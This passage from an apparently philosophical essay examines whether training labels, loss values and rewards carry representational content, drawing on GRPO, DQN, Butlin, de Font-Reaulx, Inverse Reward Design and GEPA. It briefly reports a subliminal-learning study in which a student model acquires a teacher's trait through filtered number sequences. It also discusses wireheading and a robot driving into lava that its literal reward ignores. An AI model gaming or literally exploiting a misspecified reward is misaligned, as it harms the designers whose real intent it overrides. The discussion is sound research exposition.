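With more weights, even the starting point can affect the result. In the model with two weights, training from 0.5 and 1 ends at 2.1 and 1.8, while training from 0 and 0 ends at 2.4 and 1.2. Both pairs give 6 for inputs of 2 and 1, but for new inputs of 1 and 2, the first pair gives 5.7 and the second 4.8. The label, loss function and update rule were the same in both cases.

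For linear models like this one, gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Many researchers regard such tendencies as a bias towards simplicity and use them to explain why large networks do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual model to success on new data, only theorems that do so for the simplicity of a whole class of models. Something in training usually favours solutions that work on new inputs, but its success depends on how well it fits the subject matter, and the labels do not guarantee that fit.

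Training can also affect answers that seem unrelated to the labels. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a form of distillation in which researchers tell a teacher model to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a student model on the rest. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who devised the procedure, reported in *Nature* in 2026 that models can transmit behavioural traits through such data. The targets are numbers, so a student could match all of them without having any view about owls.

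The labels, the model's structure, its starting weights and the update rule jointly determine the outputs for new inputs, so the reply that content belongs to the whole arrangement is right about what produces those outputs. But determining an outcome is not the same as representing it, since a hill and a rock's starting position determine where the rock ends up without representing that place. For each training input, the program compares the output with a separate item, the label, which it leaves unchanged. The training process usually has no such item for new inputs, so engineers have to supply the comparison themselves, with test labels that the update rule never uses.

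## Is a reward value different from a loss value?

If engineers remove the label from the running example, the training program can no longer calculate the residual or the gradient. Suppose a grader sees the output of 2 and returns only a score of −8, which is the earlier loss with its sign reversed. The score doesn't show whether the output was too high or too low, or whether another output would have scored better. The program has to test another output to get that information. An output of 2.5 would score about −6.1, which suggests that higher outputs are better.

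A score like this is a reward. In reinforcement learning, programs learn from rewards by trial and error. Researchers in the field call a label instructive feedback because it gives the right answer, and they call a reward evaluative feedback because it only scores the answer given. In the example, the label is 6 whatever the model outputs, whereas the reward depends on the output.

A score of −8 contains no more information than a loss of 8, but training uses it differently. With labels, the ordinary update rule ignores the loss value. Without labels, the update has to use the reward, because there is no other feedback.

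### How a reward changes the weights

Policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, use the reward as a multiplier. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and samples B. If B were the label, a cross-entropy update with a step size of 0.1 would raise the score for B by 0.07 and lower the scores for A and C. A policy-gradient update multiplies these changes by the reward.

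| Feedback | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Change in C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is the label | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.02 |
| Reward of 2 for B | −0.10 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Reward of 0 for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of −1 for B | +0.05 | −0.07 | +0.02 |

The model's own answer replaces the label, and the reward determines how strongly training moves the model towards or away from that answer.

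This makes a reward a better candidate for a pushmi-pullyu representation than an ordinary loss value. The update rule consumes the reward, and different rewards lead to different changes. Its content could be something like "that answer was this good" and "make it this much more likely". The number doesn't identify the answer, but a hen's food call doesn't identify a place either, and the chicks simply go to the hen. On Ward's stricter standard, the reward does no better than the residual, for the same reasons.

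The reward alone also doesn't determine whether an answer should become more likely, because most programs first subtract a baseline, such as the average of earlier rewards. Suppose a model picks A or B with equal probability, and A always earns 11 and B always earns 10. Without a baseline, A's score rises by 0.55 when the model picks A and falls by 0.50 when it picks B. With a baseline of 10.5, A's score rises by 0.025 whichever answer the model picks. The average change is 0.025 with or without the baseline, but learning is much noisier without it. A reward of 10 makes B more likely without the baseline and less likely with it, so any instruction comes from the difference between the reward and the baseline.

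### Scores that count only within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question as its baseline. As in the evolution strategy of Qiu and colleagues, the program subtracts this average from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Researchers call the results advantages.

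| Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 11, 10, 10, 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Adding 10 to every score changes nothing. But a score of 1 has a strong effect when half the group fails, a weaker one when most of it succeeds, and none when every answer is right. (In that last case, programs avoid dividing by zero by adding a tiny number to the standard deviation.)

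The score and the advantage therefore measure different things. An engineer who sees four scores of 1 can conclude that the model did well. The update rule receives four advantages of zero, which mean only that no answer scored higher than the others.

### A "loss" that does not measure error

Training software usually minimises a function, so programmers who use rewards write one whose gradient produces the update they want. They call it a loss, and researchers also call it a surrogate. A simplified GRPO loss divides each answer's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it, multiplies the result by the answer's advantage, averages these products, and reverses the sign.

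At the first update after the model has written its answers, every ratio is 1. For advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, the loss is −(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0. Any other group would also give 0, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. But the gradient is not zero, so the weights still change. If the good answers become 10 per cent more probable and the bad ones 10 per cent less, the loss falls to −(1.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1.1) ÷ 4 = −0.1. A distance from a correct answer cannot be negative, so the loss is not such a distance. The loss starts from 0 again when the model writes a new group of answers, so engineers track the average reward to see whether the model is improving.

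Some losses mix the two kinds of quantity. *What and When to Distill* (2026) uses a two-part loss to train agents to act on websites and in other environments. One part is a GRPO surrogate with its sign reversed, and the other measures how much the agent's probabilities for actions such as searching and clicking differ from a teacher's. If the first part were −0.1 and the second 0.1, the total would be 0 even though the agent still differed from the teacher.

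A program can also omit the loss value. *Policy Gradient Estimation* (2021), a tutorial, calculates the gradients at the model's outputs directly and starts the backward phase from them. Reinforcement learning therefore weakens the case that a loss value has content, and it gives the reward a use that the loss value lacks in ordinary supervised training.

### Butlin on rewards and goals

Butlin argues that reinforcement learning produces systems with goals and that supervised learning does not. The argument starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency. Dretske's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. One of the bird's internal states correlates with red pellets, and the bird learns to peck in that state partly because of the correlation. On Dretske's theory, the pecking is therefore an action.

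AlexNet, the image classifier, also meets Dretske's conditions. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training makes that pattern cause the output "panda" because of the correlation. Butlin thinks it implausible that AlexNet is an agent, and so also requires learning to be sensitive to *instrumental value*. Roughly, the system must learn to produce outputs because they help it do well later, for example by giving it access to further rewards.

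DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, meets this requirement. It estimates how much total reward will follow each action. After an action, it moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × estimated value of the best next action

where γ is a number that usually gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a player can take a left door, which gives 1 point and ends the game, or a right door, which gives no points but leads to a button worth 10. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. The first press of the button raises the button's estimate to 5. The next time the player takes the right door, the target for that door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. This exceeds the 1 point available on the left, although the right door itself has never given a point.

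AlexNet could not learn anything like this, because its output for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, and its training compares each output only with that photograph's label.

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a program learns which of several slot machines pays best. It receives rewards, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next, so Butlin holds that such programs are not generally agents. Engineers could record what a DQN player does in every situation and train another network to copy it by supervised learning. The copy would play identically, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its training was not sensitive to instrumental value. A DQN player whose weights engineers freeze after training remains an agent, because of how it learned.

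The slot machines show that receiving a reward is not enough to have a goal in Butlin's sense. Whether outputs affect later inputs also matters, and this can vary independently of the kind of feedback. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) similarly separates the source of a language model's training contexts from the signal the program uses to update the model in those contexts.

| Feedback | Outputs don't affect later inputs | Outputs affect later inputs |
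|---|---|---|
| Correct answer or teacher's probabilities | AlexNet | Student model learning from a teacher on text the student writes |
| Score | Slot machines | DQN |

Of these, only DQN is clearly an agent on Butlin's account. The student model is not one of Butlin's examples, but it would presumably not count as an agent if the teacher's probabilities only correct each word and nothing evaluates the whole sequence.

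Training a language model with GRPO is harder to classify. If an output is a whole answer, the task resembles the slot machines, because the next question doesn't depend on the answer. But if each word is an output, it becomes part of the input for the next word, and the reward is for the whole sequence. Butlin's remarks on language models support the word-by-word description, because Butlin requires a way to evaluate sequences and training in which outputs affect later inputs. But for translation programs that compare complete sentences before choosing one, Butlin counts the whole sentence as the output. The classification therefore depends on how we divide the system's behavior into outputs, which is also a difficulty for Ward.

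Even if Butlin is right, it doesn't follow that a reward value represents a goal. Butlin attributes goals to trained systems based on their history, and sets aside questions about representation. The player in the example could have the goal of getting a high score without any single reward of 0 or 10 representing that goal. Butlin later argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that systems that use a model of the environment to search ahead are capable of something that can reasonably be called acting for reasons.

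Such a system may also pursue something other than the reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares this kind of learning to an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. If the agent desires something to degree 10 and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desire. The agent then acts on its desires, which might be for candy or friendship but are generally not for the reward signal. On this picture, any instruction in the reward is for the mechanism that edits the desires.

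### Reward as evidence of value

In machine learning, researchers design rewards to communicate what they want a system to achieve. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas points out that animals have no such designer. An apple has a taste, but nothing outside the animal assigns that taste a score, so the animal's brain must somehow assign one.

In a talk, de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asked what the reward is in people. It seems to need two properties. It should be simple enough for an innate signal to provide, and it should also be what a person ultimately tries to achieve. De Font-Reaulx considers two existing views:

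- **Nativism** identifies reward with innate signals that things such as food, sex and injury trigger. This implies that people do science or love their children only as a means to such signals. It also implies that the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them, which researchers call wireheading.
- **The goal-based view** identifies reward with achieving goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem. But acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning already requires something to aim at. Such goals are also far more complex than a signal from eating.

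In de Font-Reaulx's alternative, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the mind tries to achieve rather than reward itself. De Font-Reaulx compares this to vision, where the brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object. Similarly, a reward signal updates an estimate of basic value, not an estimate of the signal itself.

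On this view, someone who produces reward signals artificially gains only misleading evidence. A person who knows where the signals come from can discount them, as with an optical illusion. Reasoning can also change an estimate without any new reward. De Font-Reaulx's example is someone who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less. A comment in the forum discussion *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values* gives a more extreme example, a sadist who feels good when hurting people but does not endorse the feeling and avoids hurting them.

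If de Font-Reaulx is right, a reward can be false. Suppose the basic value of a food is 5 and the reward signals vary around 5. The estimate will settle near 5. If sugar adds 3 to every signal, the estimate will settle near 8, which is wrong. In standard reinforcement learning, 8 would be correct by definition, because the system is supposed to maximise the rewards themselves.

The update rule can be identical whether a reward is evidence or the target, so we cannot tell from the rule alone which it is. The donut example is a better test because the person combines the reward signal with other information. By the signalling-game standard, a signal that a person can discount this way is closer to a report than to an order.

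It is also unclear how, under teleosemantics, a reward signal could describe basic value. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it accurate. Someone could pursue holiness, for instance, even if no such property existed. On Millikan's theory, a reward signal for sweetness could describe nourishment, because nourishment kept earlier animals alive, but basic value may not correspond to anything.

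### Reading a reward function for what its designer meant

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, which the robot can't observe directly. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function doesn't penalise lava. A robot that follows the function literally may drive into any lava it comes across.

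Their method assumes that designers tend to write functions that work well in the environment they have in mind. More exactly, the probability of a designer writing a particular function is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the function produces in training)

where β is larger for a more reliable designer. If the engineer had really preferred grass to dirt, a function that favoured dirt would have produced bad behaviour in training, so she would probably not have written it. The function is therefore good evidence about grass. Functions that ignore lava and functions that penalise it lead to the same behaviour where there is no lava, so what she wrote gives the robot no information about whether she minds lava.

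Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1. A direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 10. The literal robot takes the direct route. If the true penalty for lava is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the direct route has an expected total penalty of 11, so the detour is better. If the robot thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the lava penalty is 10, the expected total for the direct route falls to 7. A robot that guards against the worst case will still take the detour, because the direct route's total penalty could be 16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their method with such cautious planning, and in their simulated grid worlds the robot avoided lava that the written function did not penalise.

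They compare this with how people interpret language. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, if a shopping list says "butter" and the shop has only garlic butter, a shopper who knows the writer is baking a cake will probably not buy it. The list is still an instruction, but the shopper also uses it as evidence of what the writer wants.

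Under this approach, a written reward function can misdescribe its designer's preferences, as the engineer's does by implying that she doesn't mind lava. But the evidence about her preferences comes from the whole function and the setting in which she wrote it. A single reward of 0 for entering a lava square would not show whether she thought lava was harmless or forgot about it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the designer's true reward function as unknown and the one the agent uses as a proxy for it. One way to obtain the proxy is to infer it from the designer's choices between pairs of partial records of behaviour. The proxy is evidence of what the designer prefers, and the paper assumes that it provides no information about the environment beyond what the true reward function would provide.

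### Feedback in words

Written feedback can describe a mistake in one sentence and explain what to do about it in another, but a numerical score often includes neither. For example, a grader may give a score of 0 both to a program that fails because of a missing bracket and to one that fails because it never stops running, even though their error messages would be different.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses such messages to improve a language model's prompt, the written instructions it receives, without changing the model's weights. After the model attempts some tasks, a feedback function returns a score and, where available, text such as a compiler's error messages or a list of the criteria an answer failed. A language model then reads the prompt, a record of the attempts and the feedback, and proposes a revised prompt. The program keeps the revised prompt as a candidate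 only if it scores higher than the old one on the same small batch of tasks.

One resulting prompt, for a system that searches for documents in two rounds, contains both a description and an instruction. "First-hop documents often cover one entity or aspect" describes what the first search finds, while "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question" is an instruction for the second search. The description could also be useful for other purposes, such as deciding how many searches to run, and the system could follow the instruction without being given the reason for it.

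Turning an error message into a new instruction also resembles practical inference, which Millikan thinks the chick does not need in order to respond to the hen. A language model has to combine the message with the purpose of the task, and the same message could lead to different instructions for different tasks. By contrast, a policy-gradient update turns the reward directly into a change in the weights.

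Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO by 6 per cent on average while using up to 35 times fewer attempts. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to language being a richer medium for learning than a single number. Their comparison supports that explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of language, because GEPA changes prompts while GRPO changes weights. GEPA also still uses scores to decide which prompts to keep.

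Written feedback can change weights as well. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train AI agents on what happens after each of their actions, such as a user's reply or a test result. They distinguish evaluative signals from what they call directive ones. A judge model votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neither, and the majority vote becomes a reward of +1, −1 or 0. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction, such as "You should have checked the file first", and turns any such correction into a short hint.

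The program then adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates the probability the same model would then give each word. These probabilities work something like labels: they become the targets for training the model without the hint. If the hint raises the probability of "open" at some point in the text from 0.1 to 0.7, training makes "open" more likely there even without the hint.

Wang and colleagues add the two signals together in one loss because each provides information the other lacks. A hint gives guidance about individual words, but many replies don't contain one. For example, a user who writes "thanks, looks good" provides a reward of +1 but no correction.
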